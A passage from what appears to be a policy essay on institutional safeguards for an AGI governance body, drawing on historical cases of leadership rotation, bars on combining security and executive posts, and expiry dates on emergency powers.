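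The Mexican presidency was worth much more. A revolution began in 1910 against Porfirio Díaz, who had ruled for most of the previous 35 years, and its leaders made "no re-election" a founding principle. In the 1920s Congress weakened the rule so that a former president, Álvaro Obregón, could return after a term away. He won the 1928 election, but an assassin killed him before he took office. His ally Plutarco Elías Calles then dominated three presidents from behind the scenes over the next six years. Congress restored the full ban in 1933. Calles had supported Lázaro Cárdenas for president, but Cárdenas exiled him in 1936.

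From then on, each president served a single six-year term. As Meng describes, the outgoing president picked the next one, and the ruling party stayed in power until 2000. The rule was tested at least once, around 1951, when supporters of President Miguel Alemán suggested a second term. They dropped the idea after Cárdenas and others objected. A president had enormous power for six years, but politicians who hoped for posts under the next one had a strong reason to make sure he left.

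In Argentina, the commanders of the army, navy and air force seized power in March 1976 and formed a three-man junta. Each commander, including the navy's Emilio Massera, who wanted to be president, gave up his seat when he retired from his command, usually after two or three years. Four generals held the presidency in less than eight years. Jorge Videla, the first, left in 1981. Roberto Viola lasted less than nine months before the junta replaced him with Leopoldo Galtieri, who fell after losing the Falklands War in 1982.

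Argentina's junta, like Chile's, was made up of commanders from separate military services. Chile's commanders abandoned their plan to rotate the presidency, and Pinochet came to dominate the junta. The members of Argentina's junta changed regularly, and none of them gained that kind of control. Each retirement at the top also opened promotions at the ranks below, so many officers benefited when a commander left on time. But all four presidents came from the army, so the presidency never rotated between the services. Turnover also didn't protect people outside the junta, whose forces killed thousands.

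### Florence, the Soviet Union and China

Renaissance Florence had one of the fastest rotations on record. The nine members of its governing council, the Signoria, all left office after two months, so the city had to fill 54 places a year. A committee voted on which citizens were eligible, and officials drew names from leather bags. Other officials, called *accoppiatori*, decided which names went into which bag.

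After Cosimo de' Medici returned from exile in 1434, his allies kept trusted *accoppiatori* in place and let them limit each draw to a few names, so people outside the Medici circle had little chance of being selected. Cosimo held the highest post in the Signoria only three times, for six months in all. Yet his family dominated Florence for most of the 60 years after his return, while the offices kept changing hands every two months. Rapid turnover probably helped them, because no member of the Signoria had time to build a rival following.

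In 1961, Nikita Khrushchev introduced compulsory turnover in the Soviet Communist Party's rules. Each regular election had to replace at least a quarter of the Central Committee and of its inner leadership, the Presidium. Presidium members could normally serve no more than three terms in a row, but leaders of recognized authority could stay longer if three-quarters of voters agreed. Lower committees had to replace a third or a half of their members.

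The rule therefore threatened ordinary officials more than Khrushchev, who had introduced it. Yugoslavia's 1963 constitution favored its leader more openly. It set a four-year presidential term but gave Josip Broz Tito unlimited tenure, as Ginsburg and colleagues note. In the Soviet Union, Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, and the party dropped the compulsory quotas in 1966 under Leonid Brezhnev, who led it until he died in 1982. Many officials who approved the repeal were protecting their own jobs.

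China's 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. But the president's power comes mainly from two other posts, general secretary of the Communist Party and chairman of the Central Military Commission, and neither had a written term limit. In March 2018 the legislature removed the limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to 2. Xi Jinping could have kept the more important posts anyway, so the change mattered largely because other politicians took it as a sign that he did not plan to leave.

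Xi Jinping's predecessors had governed under the watch of powerful retired leaders. *In the Shadows of Great Men* (Jiang, Xi and Xie) argues that when ageing leaders try to manage their succession, they create an important but temporary check on their successors. The older generation's influence faded and the party had no written rule to replace it, which may help to explain why a limit that had seemed settled disappeared so easily.

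The rotation of Yugoslavia's collective presidency broke down in May 1991, when Serbia used the four votes it controlled to keep Croatia's Stjepan Mesić from taking his turn as chair. He got the post only weeks later, under European pressure.

### Eligibility, heirs and the real centre of power

These cases differ in who decided which people were eligible, who gained from the next turn, and whether the rotating office had real power.

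| Case | Who controlled eligibility or succession | Who gained from the next turn | Where power lay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Parliament, by custom following seniority | The next councillor in line | The seven councillors together | Held |
| Mexico after 1934 | The outgoing president | Politicians hoping for office | The presidency | Held |
| Argentina, 1976–83 | The army, navy and air force, each for its own seat | Officers awaiting promotion | The junta and the presidency | Held |
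| Florence after 1434 | Allies of the Medici | Mostly the Medici's friends | Whoever filled the bags | Offices rotated, but the Medici ruled |
| Soviet Union, 1961–66 | The party leadership | Junior officials with little say | The Presidium | Repealed |
| China to 2018 | The party leadership | No clear successor | Party and military posts | Repealed |
| Yugoslavia, 1991 | The eight members, by vote | Croatia | The governments of the republics | Blocked for weeks |

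Control over eligibility can make all the other details of a rotation rule irrelevant. The Medici controlled who could hold office in Florence, so cutting terms from two months to two weeks would not have weakened them. Mexico's presidents also picked their successors, but the term limit still held. The difference seems to be that a Mexican president's successor received the full powers of the office, while the men the Medici picked served two months in a post that depended on people the Medici controlled.

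For rotation to hold, those who gain from the next turn need enough power to insist on it. Younger Soviet officials would have benefited from compulsory turnover, but their seniors wrote the rules. In Argentina, those who stood to gain included officers who commanded troops. On an AGI body with a fixed order of rotation, the next chair and the government behind them would have the clearest reason to object if the current chair refused to leave. It would therefore be unwise to have one chair succeeded by another who depends on the same government.

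Rotating an office does little if the leader's power comes from somewhere else. Stalin built his power as the party's general secretary, a job that began in 1922 as staffing and paperwork, and did not become head of the government until 1941. Rotating the chair of Politburo meetings every year would hardly have slowed him. Under the Intelsat for AGI proposal, rotating the chair of the board would do almost nothing to restrain the US, which would have a majority of the votes and run the project from day to day.

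The AGI charter should therefore list the chair's powers, such as setting the agenda, distributing test results and supervising the staff, and transfer them all together to the next chair. It should also make each handover automatic. If the new chair needs a confirming vote or a predecessor's signature, a hostile bloc can withhold it, as Serbia's did.

### Lost expertise and permanent staff

Members of an AGI body would need to judge safety cases, understand test results and know when a technical team was hiding something. Regular departures make this harder. If terms are evenly staggered and everyone serves a full term, the members at any moment have served half a term on average. That is four and a half years for nine-year terms and 18 months for three-year terms. For Florence's two-month terms, it was one month.

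Term limits may remove less expertise than they appear to, because knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. A member who last worked with frontier systems eight years ago may no longer understand the technology well, despite knowing the body's procedures. Rotating only the chair avoids most of the loss, since former chairs stay on as members. A charter can also require the next chair to be named a year early, to allow time to learn the job.

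A more serious danger is that power moves to people who have no term limits. John Carey and colleagues surveyed legislators in all 50 American states in 2002 and found that term limits had strengthened governors and the bureaucracy at the legislature's expense. On an AGI body, a chief of staff with 15 years' service would know which engineers to trust, which tests had been awkward and how earlier members had voted. New members would depend on that person for the information they needed to make decisions. The chief of staff could then dominate the body without holding a key, or help a former chair to do so.

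Limits should therefore also apply to the head of the staff and to anyone who controls the machines or the members' access to information. Key-holders could hire a few advisers of their own, so that they do not all depend on one office. Hastings-Woodhouse's separate audit and risk-monitoring teams would also reduce that dependence. Even with these measures, if staff leave as often as the members, the body would lose what they have learned, and the companies it oversees would then know more than any of its members or staff.

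Ginsburg and colleagues discuss a compromise that would keep experienced people in office but reduce their power. A constitution could give an executive fewer powers with each additional term, or make later terms shorter. Liberia shortened later terms in 1943, when it allowed a president an eight-year term followed by four-year terms. Similarly, a former chair of an AGI body could return for a shorter period, with no say over appointments. No published plan appears to propose this for AGI.

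### Separate grades for chairs and members

Rotating the chair has not been proven to keep one person from taking control. The Swiss presidency has changed hands peacefully since 1848, but the office has so little power that its record doesn't show what would happen if someone tried to keep it. Yugoslavia's rotation broke down when a bloc with half the votes opposed the next chair. Neither case shows how much the rule mattered apart from the balance of power around it. An AGI body should probably rotate its chair anyway, because it would lose little expertise by doing so and each successor would have a reason to enforce the handover date.

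Limits on length of service, including bars on reappointment, have a mixed record. They have stopped ambitious leaders from staying in office in many countries, but much more reliably in democracies, and usually because other people were ready to resist. They are worth including if members cannot extend their own terms, time already served still counts under a new charter, and the limits also cover the permanent officials on whom members rely.

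## Bars on combining security command with executive office

A chair who also commands a security force can pressure colleagues in ways that no rule about terms or appointers addresses. The chair can find out whom they meet, hint at having a damaging file on them, or order guards to stop them on the way to a vote. Colleagues who know this have a reason to keep quiet even if the chair never does any of these things.

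The volunteer's dilemma gives a rough idea of the effect. If fear of arrest raises the expected harm of objecting from a quarter to three-quarters of the benefit, the chance that none of nine members objects rises from 21 to 72 per cent.

Surveillance also makes it harder for members to organize against the chair. In a six-of-nine body, a member who wants to block the chair needs three partners. If each approach to a colleague has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the chair, the member has about a 73 per cent chance of sounding out three people undetected. If the chair's staff read members' messages and the risk rises to 50 per cent, that chance falls to 12.5 per cent.

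Soviet leaders faced this danger after Stalin died in March 1953. Lavrentiy Beria, a member of the new collective leadership, took charge of a single ministry that combined the ordinary and secret police. His men guarded the Kremlin, so colleagues who wanted to remove him turned to the army, and in June a group of officers arrested him at a leadership meeting. In 1954 his former colleagues moved the secret police out of the ministry and into a separate body, the KGB.

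### A bar, a waiting period and a split

A bar on combined offices forbids anyone from holding an executive post and a security post at the same time. Compliance is easy to check, but a leader can comply and still control both posts by giving the security post to a loyal deputy. The bar also doesn't stop a security chief from resigning and immediately taking the top executive post.

A waiting period prevents someone from moving straight from a security command into executive office. American law requires former military officers to wait before becoming secretary of defence, originally for ten years. Congress waived the rule for George Marshall in 1950, James Mattis in 2017 and Lloyd Austin in 2021. A president cannot grant a waiver alone, but Congress has never refused one. Mexico's constitution requires serving officers and cabinet ministers who run for president to leave their posts at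 least six months before the election.

A six-month gap between leading a security service and taking executive office is probably too short. Yuri Andropov left the KGB in May 1982, after running it for 15 years, and became the Soviet leader that November. The gap should be long enough for a successor to replace the former chief's closest associates, which is likely to take years.

The third option is to split the security services among several commanders, so that nobody can arrest everyone else. Augusto Pinochet was both president of Chile and commander of its army, which a bar on holding both posts would have forbidden, but the commanders of the other services could still block his laws. Similarly, the army rescued Beria's colleagues only because he did not command it.

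Dictators also split their security forces to protect themselves. A ruler who controls two rival services can use each against the other, and creating a new paramilitary unit is one of the eight signs of personalization. A split protects the body's other members only if the services have different commanders and the chair cannot replace all of those commanders.

### Measuring a ruler's control of the security forces

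Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz have data on dictatorships from 1946 to 2010. For each year they record which of the eight signs a ruler shows, including the four that concern force, and combine the answers into a single score. For a sign that is either present or absent, models of this kind assume that

P(sign present) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ruler's overall degree of personal control, b is the level at which the sign appears half the time, and a measures how sharply the sign separates strong rulers from weak ones. If a is 2, a ruler one unit above b has an 88 per cent chance of showing the sign. The model works backwards from the signs to estimate θ.

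The score is useful for comparing rulers, but it cannot show that controlling the security forces makes a ruler dominant, because its definition of dominance includes that control. It also measures control rather than office. A ruler whose brother runs the secret police may count as controlling it without holding any security post, so the data do not test whether a formal bar would help.

### Defence ministers as a check

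Meng studies the post of defence minister, which a constitution can regulate more easily. In her research on African governments, she looks at whether rulers gave the post to someone else and how long that person kept it. A ruler who gives it away, she writes, "hands the (figurative) sword to someone else while pointing it at herself". A minister who stays for years acquires staff, money and a following, so other politicians know whom to support if the ruler breaks a promise to them.

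Tanzania's presidents regularly appointed a defence minister. In Guinea, Sékou Touré went without one for more than half his time in office, and the ministers he appointed lasted less than three years on average. Mobutu Sese Seko named himself defence minister and decided all important promotions. He ruled what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo from 1965 to 1997 but left no regime that could outlast him.

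These contrasts fit Meng's theory, but they don't show how much a defence minister contributes to restraining a ruler. Tanzania also had a term limit and a named successor, and a ruler too weak to keep the defence post may be easier to restrain for other reasons. A better test would compare governments that differed only in who held the post.

A minister with enough control over the security forces to restrain a ruler may also be able to overthrow him. Meng reports 236 successful coups and 235 failed attempts in dictatorships between 1950 and 2014, which helps to explain why rulers keep the security post themselves or reshuffle the people who hold it. If the chair of a committee doesn't command security, the committee therefore has to watch both the chair and the person who does.

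Long service makes this worse. J. Edgar Hoover led the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years and collected damaging information about politicians. He died in office in 1972, and in 1976 Congress limited directors to a single ten-year term. A long fixed term is a reasonable compromise, because a security chief who expects to lose the job soon cannot resist the chair, and one who never leaves may end up controlling everybody. The FBI version is incomplete because presidents can still dismiss the director.

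### The Soviet decision of 1964

When Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, the party's Central Committee decided that one person should no longer be both party leader and premier. Khrushchev had held both posts since 1958, as Stalin had from 1941. Leonid Brezhnev became party leader and Alexei Kosygin premier, and no later party leader held both posts.

Kosygin had some independence at first. He launched an economic reform in 1965 and held talks with President Lyndon Johnson in 1967. But Brezhnev ran the party apparatus, which controlled appointments throughout the state, including many in Kosygin's government. By the early 1970s Brezhnev had taken over the most important dealings with foreign leaders, and the economic reform had faded.

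The decision did not mention the security services. Alexander Shelepin, a former KGB chief and Brezhnev's most dangerous rival, had an ally running the agency. In 1967 Andropov replaced that ally, and Shelepin moved to a much weaker job in charge of the trade unions. Old associates of Brezhnev became Andropov's deputies, and another already ran the ordinary police. Brezhnev also chaired the Defence Council, which oversaw the armed forces. He therefore had friends in command of every service that could have threatened him, without becoming a minister himself.

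The decision also did not cover the post of head of state. Nikolai Podgorny held it from 1965 until 1977, when the Central Committee dropped him from the Politburo and Brezhnev became head of state himself. Kosygin resigned as premier in 1980, shortly before his death, and Nikolai Tikhonov, who had known Brezhnev for decades, succeeded him. Different people still held the posts of party leader and premier, but the premier was no longer Brezhnev's rival.

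The rule may have slowed Brezhnev, who took more than twelve years to become head of state and consulted his colleagues far more than Stalin had. But those colleagues had just removed one leader and could have removed another, which would have made him cautious under any rule. The case does show that a precise bar can hold for decades while power builds up in posts it doesn't cover.

### Vietnam's four pillars

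Vietnam's Communist Party traditionally divided its top posts among four people: the party chief, the state president, the prime minister and the head of the National Assembly. DW's *Is Vietnam becoming more like China?* (2026) describes this "four pillars" system as an informal norm that reduced the risk of one person dominating. The other communist states had all merged the party leadership with the presidency by 2024, according to Radio Free Asia's *Việt Nam* (2024).

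Vietnam's norm of separating the presidency from the party leadership had already lapsed once, when the president died in 2018 and the party chief, Nguyen Phu Trong, took over the presidency. He held both posts until 2021, when he also won a third term as party chief, although his predecessors had observed a limit of two.

To Lam joined Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security in 1979 and ran it from 2016 to 2024, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam's Party chief To Lam elected state president for 2026-31 term* (2026). The ministry investigates crime and watches critics of the party. As minister he enforced Trong's anti-corruption campaign, which brought down hundreds of officials, including two presidents and the head of the National Assembly.

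The Standard's *Vietnam's To Lam* quotes Zachary Abuza of the National War College in Washington, who argues that To Lam used investigations to "systematically take down rivals in the politburo" who could have become party chief. Outsiders cannot easily verify the motive, since Trong had started the campaign and some of the officials may well have been corrupt. Whatever the motive, the investigations removed people who stood between To Lam and the top posts.

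To Lam went straight from Vietnam's public security ministry to the presidency in May 2024. Party chief Nguyen Phu Trong died in July, and To Lam took over that post as well in August. He gave up the presidency on 21 October, and Luong Cuong, an army general, succeeded him. DW reports that To Lam stepped back under pressure, and The Straits Times' *From top cop to reformist, Vietnam's To Lam cements his grip* cites officials who said he did so reluctantly. He kept meeting foreign leaders and representing Vietnam abroad, so Cuong took over the title but not much of the president's role.

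The separation lasted less than 18 months. In January 2026 the Central Committee unanimously reappointed To Lam as party chief. The Business Times' *To Lam retains Vietnam's top job in pivotal leadership refresh* (2026) reports that President Cuong and the prime minister lost their seats on the committee, so they could not continue in senior posts. On 7 April the National Assembly elected To Lam president by 495 votes to 0, with five members absent.

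### What the Vietnamese custom lacked

No written rule forbade the combination, and anyone who called To Lam's second post a breach would have had to explain why the party had accepted the same arrangement under Trong a few years earlier. When a leader dies in office, the vacancy is urgent, and an unwritten custom does not specify who may fill it or for how long.

The custom also covered the wrong posts. It kept the party chief out of the largely ceremonial presidency but did not stop a police minister from becoming party chief. After To Lam left the police ministry, his former deputy Luong Tam Quang succeeded him. To Lam has also been secretary of the party's Central Military Commission since August 2024, according to Vietnam News Agency's *Party General Secretary To Lam elected as State President for 2026–2031 term* (2026). In June 2026 he set the police their tasks for the rest of the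 year, according to Viet Nam News' *Top leader hails crime-fighting efforts, sets security tasks for second half* (2026).

Senior officials would have had to enforce the custom, and the police could investigate them. A written rule would have faced the same problem. A two-year waiting period after leaving the ministry would have kept To Lam out of both vacancies in 2024 only if his colleagues had refused to waive it, and they had already let Trong exceed his two terms. To Lam may now influence any written rule himself, because he chairs the committee reviewing the party's statutes (*Party Statutes must be practical, future-ready*, Viet Nam News, August 2026).

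To Lam still faces some restraints. His colleagues made him give up a post in October 2024. The army has its own command and large business interests, and analysts cited in The Japan News' *Vietnam Leader To Lam Consolidates Power with Reelection* (2026) say the growth of police power has sharpened an old rivalry between the army and the police. A conservative faction led by the military is also wary of his reforms. According to DW, he has not purged senior generals as Xi Jinping has, and has yet to show that he can dominate the system to the same degree.

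The Council on Foreign Relations' *At Vietnam's Party Congress, To Lam Entrenches Repression and Targets Growth* (2026) is less hopeful, concluding that the army was outmaneuvered in January and that Vietnam now has one-man rule in practice. The unanimous votes do not settle the disagreement, because the assembly approves whomever the party nominates. If the army still restrains To Lam, it is because the armed services remain split, even though the custom of dividing the top posts has ended.

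### Jay Clayton's overlapping posts

Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence since August 2026, kept that post when he took charge of President Trump's Super Intelligence Force in October. *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reports that he took on a third post in late November, as acting national cyber director until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer.

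Clayton's position is very different from the one To Lam held as police minister. His intelligence post lets him coordinate spy agencies and advise the president, but it gives him no troops and no power of arrest. The Super Intelligence Force cannot license or block an AI system, and its recommendations are due by 1 February 2027. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that the force is considering whether to make AI companies report incidents. Its other members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

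One practical argument for the overlap is that AI systems can carry out cyberattacks, so the same agencies deal with AI and cybersecurity. Clayton was already working with the cyber office and the National Security Agency through his AI role. Separate agencies also withhold information from one another. Congress created his intelligence post in 2004 largely because the CIA and the FBI had failed to share what they knew before the attacks of September 2001.

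These reasons are good enough for a body that only gives advice. They would be weaker if its members voted on which systems companies could release, because the chair would oversee agencies able to collect information on anyone who disagreed. A temporary arrangement could also easily become permanent.

A bar that applied only to permanent appointments would not have prevented Clayton's appointment as acting cyber director. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* cites a White House official who explained that Davies could not run the office while her nomination was pending. How long Clayton holds this third job therefore depends on how quickly the Senate acts. An AGI charter should apply the bar to acting officials too, and name in advance a deputy who can fill each vacancy.

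The US president combines security command with executive office, since the constitution makes the president commander-in-chief. Many democracies have some version of this arrangement and rely on courts, legislatures and control of the budget to keep an elected leader from using the forces against opponents. This is a serious objection to treating the combination as intolerable in itself. But an AGI committee might have no voters, no independent court and no outside control of its budget, and its members would then have little protection if the chair controlled the guards.

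### Security posts on an AGI body

An AGI body may have no soldiers or police of its own, but some of its technical staff would have comparable power over its members.

| Post | What the holder could do to other members |
|---|---|
| Custodian of the key shares | Issue new shares to allies, or delay one that a dissenting member needs |
| Head of information security | Read members' messages, lock their accounts or restrict their access to test results |
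| Head of staff monitoring | Open investigations and suspend clearances |
| Commander of the guards at data centres | Keep members, inspectors or engineers out |
| Commander of military or police AI | Watch or threaten members with the help of very few people |

Neither the chair nor any other key-holder should hold any of these posts, since a future chair will usually come from among the key-holders. No one should hold two of the posts either. Someone who ran both information security and staff monitoring could find a damaging message and then use it to open an investigation.

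Staff monitoring is the least obvious danger on the list. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one to withdraw the security clearance of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, an adviser who had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, pushed the case, and the FBI passed him reports of Oppenheimer's private discussions with his lawyers. On an AGI body, a suspended clearance could shut a member out of every important meeting without anyone voting to remove them. The charter should therefore let members keep their access until a panel that the chair did not choose has reviewed the evidence.

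The choice of security officials matters as much as the ban on combining posts, because Brezhnev and To Lam both had associates in charge of the police. The other key-holders could choose these officials without the chair, but the chair's allies could block a candidate just as easily unless the threshold also fell. When all nine members vote and six must agree, a chair with three allies can block a candidate. If the chair abstains and six of the other eight must agree, three allies can still block. With a threshold of five out of eight, blocking would take four allies, and the chair would still need five to push through a favourite.

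Waiting periods need extra precautions when the candidate has run information security. A former police minister loses influence over time as contacts retire, but a former head of information security may have kept copies of files or left a hidden way into the system. The body should replace its keys and passwords on the day that person leaves and ask outside auditors to look for anything left behind. A wait of several years would also shrink an already small pool of qualified people, so it may be enough to apply the wait only to the chair and let former security officials serve as ordinary members sooner.

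These rules would apply only to the body's own officials. In a project such as Intelsat for AGI, each member government's leader would still command that country's army and spy agencies. In early 2003, the US National Security Agency asked its British counterpart to help it eavesdrop on six undecided members of the UN Security Council before an expected vote on Iraq. The US and Britain failed to win enough support and withdrew their resolution, perhaps because the six delegates answered to their own governments, whose officials the US could spy on but had no power to arrest.

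In an international body, each government could supply its own delegate's guards and communications, and staff from several countries could guard each data centre. The American leader could give the guards orders without holding a post on the body. Adding the choice of guards to the list of major decisions in Intelsat for AGI would therefore probably protect the smaller members better than a ban on holding two posts.

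### Grade: unproven

The grade for bars on combining security command with executive office is *unproven*. There is good evidence that rulers seek control of the security forces, but neither the Soviet nor the Vietnamese case tested such a bar. The Soviet decision left those forces out, and Vietnam's custom did not restrict a police minister's promotion. Waiting periods are also *unproven* against a leader whose colleagues are afraid to enforce them. Splitting the services is *mixed*, since it protected other members in Moscow in 1953 and in Chile when different people commanded the forces. An AGI body should adopt the bar because it imposes little burden, but should put more effort into ensuring that no one person ever controls its guards, keys and investigators together.

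## Expiry dates on emergency powers

A body that needs six of nine votes may be too slow when someone steals a model or an AI system escapes its controls. Its charter may therefore let the chair act first and consult the others later. The chair could then keep the emergency powers after the danger has passed. A sunset clause reduces this risk by making the powers lapse unless the members agree to renew them.

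Suppose a nine-member body with a threshold of six gives its chair emergency powers with no end date. Revoking them takes six votes, so the chair can keep them with three allies. If the powers instead expire after 30 days and renewal takes six votes, the chair needs five allies. Members who object can then withhold their votes instead of organizing a motion against the chair.

### Choices for a charter's drafters

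About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions, which differ in who declares the emergency, who uses the powers and who can extend them. The Roman Republic did not let the person who declared an emergency use the powers. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes how the Senate would propose a dictatorship to the two consuls, who headed the government for a year at a time. A consul then appointed the dictator but could not choose himself. The consuls lost power when they declared an emergency, so they had a reason to wait until they really needed to.

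The length of each period matters less if the emergency can be renewed repeatedly. Portugal's constitution limits most emergencies to 15 days and Israel's basic law limits them to a year, but both allow repeated renewals. When Ackerman wrote, Israel had been in a state of emergency for its entire existence. Shorter periods require more votes, but a legislature that votes every month may start to treat renewal as a formality.

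A constitution can also limit the number of renewals. Poland's president can declare an emergency for up to 90 days, and parliament can extend it once, for 60 more. Ackerman thinks this is a mistake, because if the danger outlasts the legal limit, officials will be tempted to break the law.

The last choice is which rules nobody may change during an emergency. Poland's constitution bars changes to itself and to the election laws during that time. Without such a ban, a leader can use the emergency to change who will vote on the next renewal.

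### Escalating majorities

Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposes making each renewal harder to win than the one before. He wrote after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and expected every new attack to bring another round of repressive laws. Under his plan, the executive could act alone for a week if the legislature was sitting, or two weeks if it had to reassemble. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would need 60 per cent, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later renewal 80 per cent.

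For a body of nine, each percentage rounds up to a whole number of votes:

| Renewal | Share needed | Votes of nine | Allies the chair needs | Refusals that end the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | More than half | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Second | 60% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Third | 70% | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Fourth and later | 80% | 8 | 7 | 2 |

Suppose the chair always votes to renew and each of the other eight members has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others and of earlier votes. The chance that a renewal passes is 99 per cent the first time, 94 per cent the second, 80 per cent the third and 50 per cent each time after that. With a vote every two months, the emergency has about a 9 per cent chance of lasting a year. If every renewal needed only five votes, that chance would be 94 per cent.

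Ackerman expects the rule to affect behaviour long before the last stage. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers with restraint. Legislators who supported the first two renewals can oppose the third without looking weak. But needing opposition votes also gives the president a stronger motive to hide abuses, so Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to every document. The opposition would offer three candidates to chair each committee, and the governing party would pick the one it disliked least.

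A leader might try to escape the higher thresholds by letting an emergency lapse and declaring a new one the next day. Ackerman would prevent this by lowering the required majority only gradually. If an emergency ended at the 80 per cent stage, a new one would need 80 per cent for two months, then 70, then 60, then a simple majority.

Under South Africa's 1996 constitution, parliament can approve an emergency for 21 days and extend it for up to three months by simple majority, but further extensions need 60 per cent of the National Assembly. Ackerman calls this a breakthrough, though he notes that the African National Congress then held 266 of the 400 seats, enough to renew an emergency by itself. It has held 159 since the 2024 election, so it would now need votes from other parties.

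South Africa's 60 per cent rule went untested during the COVID-19 pandemic because the government used a different law. It declared a "state of disaster", which a minister extended a month at a time for two years without a vote in the Assembly. This choice also had advantages for citizens, because the disaster law did not let the government suspend some rights outright, as the constitutional route would have. An AGI charter that sets strict terms for emergencies should apply them to any power that lets the chair skip the usual vote, whatever the chair calls it.

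### Rome's six-month dictatorship

A Roman dictator had to leave office within six months, and nobody could renew the term. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators over three hundred years, none of whom overstayed. The dictators had enormous military and police powers, but they relied on the Senate for money and had no authority to start offensive wars. Their soldiers were mostly citizens who expected to go home after the campaign.

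The Romans then appointed no dictators for 120 years, during which their armies changed. Long wars overseas produced soldiers who looked to their general for land and other rewards. Lucius Cornelius Sulla led such an army into Rome and won a civil war. In 82 BC an assembly in no position to refuse passed a law making him dictator with no time limit. He stepped down voluntarily a few years later, after killing hundreds of his opponents and rewriting much of the constitution.

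Julius Caesar also won a civil war, and his terms as dictator grew longer. He held the post for eleven days in 49 BC, then for about a year, and in 46 BC accepted it for ten years. He became dictator for life early in 44 BC, and a group of senators killed him that March. Mark Antony then had the dictatorship abolished. The following year, Antony, Octavian and Lepidus obtained similar powers for five years under another title. They later renewed these powers for another five years, and Octavian eventually became the first emperor.

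The six-month limit on Roman dictators held for centuries among aristocrats who could not easily overpower one another. It did not restrain a general whose army obeyed him rather than the Senate, because he could have a new law passed that left out the limit.

### Renewal by a captured legislature

Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself, was due to expire on 1 April 1937. It also barred the cabinet from interfering with the two houses of parliament or the powers of the president. The act passed by 444 votes to 94 while stormtroopers filled the building and the Communist deputies were in custody, in hiding or abroad.

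A constitutional amendment needed two-thirds of the votes, and the government would have had about 69 per cent even if every missing Communist and Social Democrat had come and voted no. The Catholic Centre Party cast the deciding votes. Its leaders had received promises from Hitler and feared what would happen if they refused.

By July 1933 the Nazis were the only legal party. The government abolished the upper house in February 1934, and Hitler took over the president's powers that August. The lower house, now full of Nazis, renewed the Enabling Act in 1937 and again in 1939. In 1943 Hitler extended it by his own decree. The four-year limit had no effect because, by the first deadline, he had already replaced the people who could have refused renewal. In Florence, the Medici's allies had similarly kept renewing special councils that were supposed to be temporary.

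El Salvador's constitution lets the government suspend rights for a much shorter period of no more than 30 days, according to the Comparative Constitutions Project's English translation, *El Salvador 1983 (rev. 2014)*. A new decree can extend the suspension for the same period if the circumstances continue. Otherwise, the rights return automatically. Suspending the right to a defence lawyer or the 72-hour limit on detention without a judge requires the votes of three-quarters of the legislature.

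In May 2020 the expiry date briefly gave El Salvador's legislature real power. Opposition parties controlled it and had extended a COVID-19 emergency twice. They refused a third extension because President Nayib Bukele's government had not properly explained how it was spending about $179 million on supplies, as Llanos and colleagues recount. Bukele extended the emergency anyway, and the Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court ruled his decree unconstitutional. Until July, he kept issuing decrees that bypassed both the legislature and the court. His party won a majority in February 2021, and on 1 May, its first day in office, the new legislature removed the chamber's judges and the attorney general.

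Bukele's government declared El Salvador's current state of exception on 27 March 2022, after gangs killed dozens of people in a single day. The legislature approved its 57th extension on 24 November 2026, with 57 deputies in favour, one against and two absent, according to Diario Digital Cronio's *Asamblea extiende el régimen de excepción en El Salvador* (2026). The votes in favour represented 95 per cent of the 60 seats, enough to meet even Ackerman's highest threshold. The October renewal also received 57 votes, according to Diario Co Latino's *Asamblea concede prórroga 56 del régimen de excepción* (2026).

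El Salvador's monthly vote to extend its state of exception has become routine. Infobae's *El Salvador prorrogó el régimen de excepción ante alertas por reclutamiento* (2026) reports that the governing party put the November request on the agenda with the usual procedures waived. The government argued that gangs still communicate through encrypted messages and are trying to recruit children. Police and soldiers have detained more than 93,000 people since 2022, and the government reports more than 12,500 convictions.

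Many Salvadorans support the measures because murders have fallen sharply, and Bukele won re-election easily in 2024, so the renewals may reflect what most voters want. But the legislature has changed the political system while the emergency was in force. It cut its own size from 84 seats to 60 in 2023, which made it harder for small parties to win seats, and abolished presidential term limits in 2025. Poland's ban on changing election laws or the constitution during an emergency covers both changes, though a party with this many votes might have removed the ban first.

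### Renewal by the person who holds the power

In the United States, the president both declares and renews national emergencies. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president issues a notice in the preceding 90 days that it will continue, so a president can keep emergency powers by issuing one notice a year.

Congress could originally end an emergency by a simple majority of both houses, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court made that impossible in 1983, in a case about Jagdish Chadha, whom immigration officials had allowed to stay in the country. The House of Representatives had voted to deport him, and the court held that Congress cannot reverse such a decision without passing a law, which the president may veto. According to a commentary in The Hill, Congress had not bothered to define an emergency in the 1976 act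 because it expected to be able to end one easily.

In 1985 Congress changed the act to match the ruling. If the president vetoes a resolution to end an emergency, two-thirds of each house must vote to override the veto, so 34 of the 100 senators can keep the emergency in force. In 2019, 59 senators and a majority of the House voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to build a wall on the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

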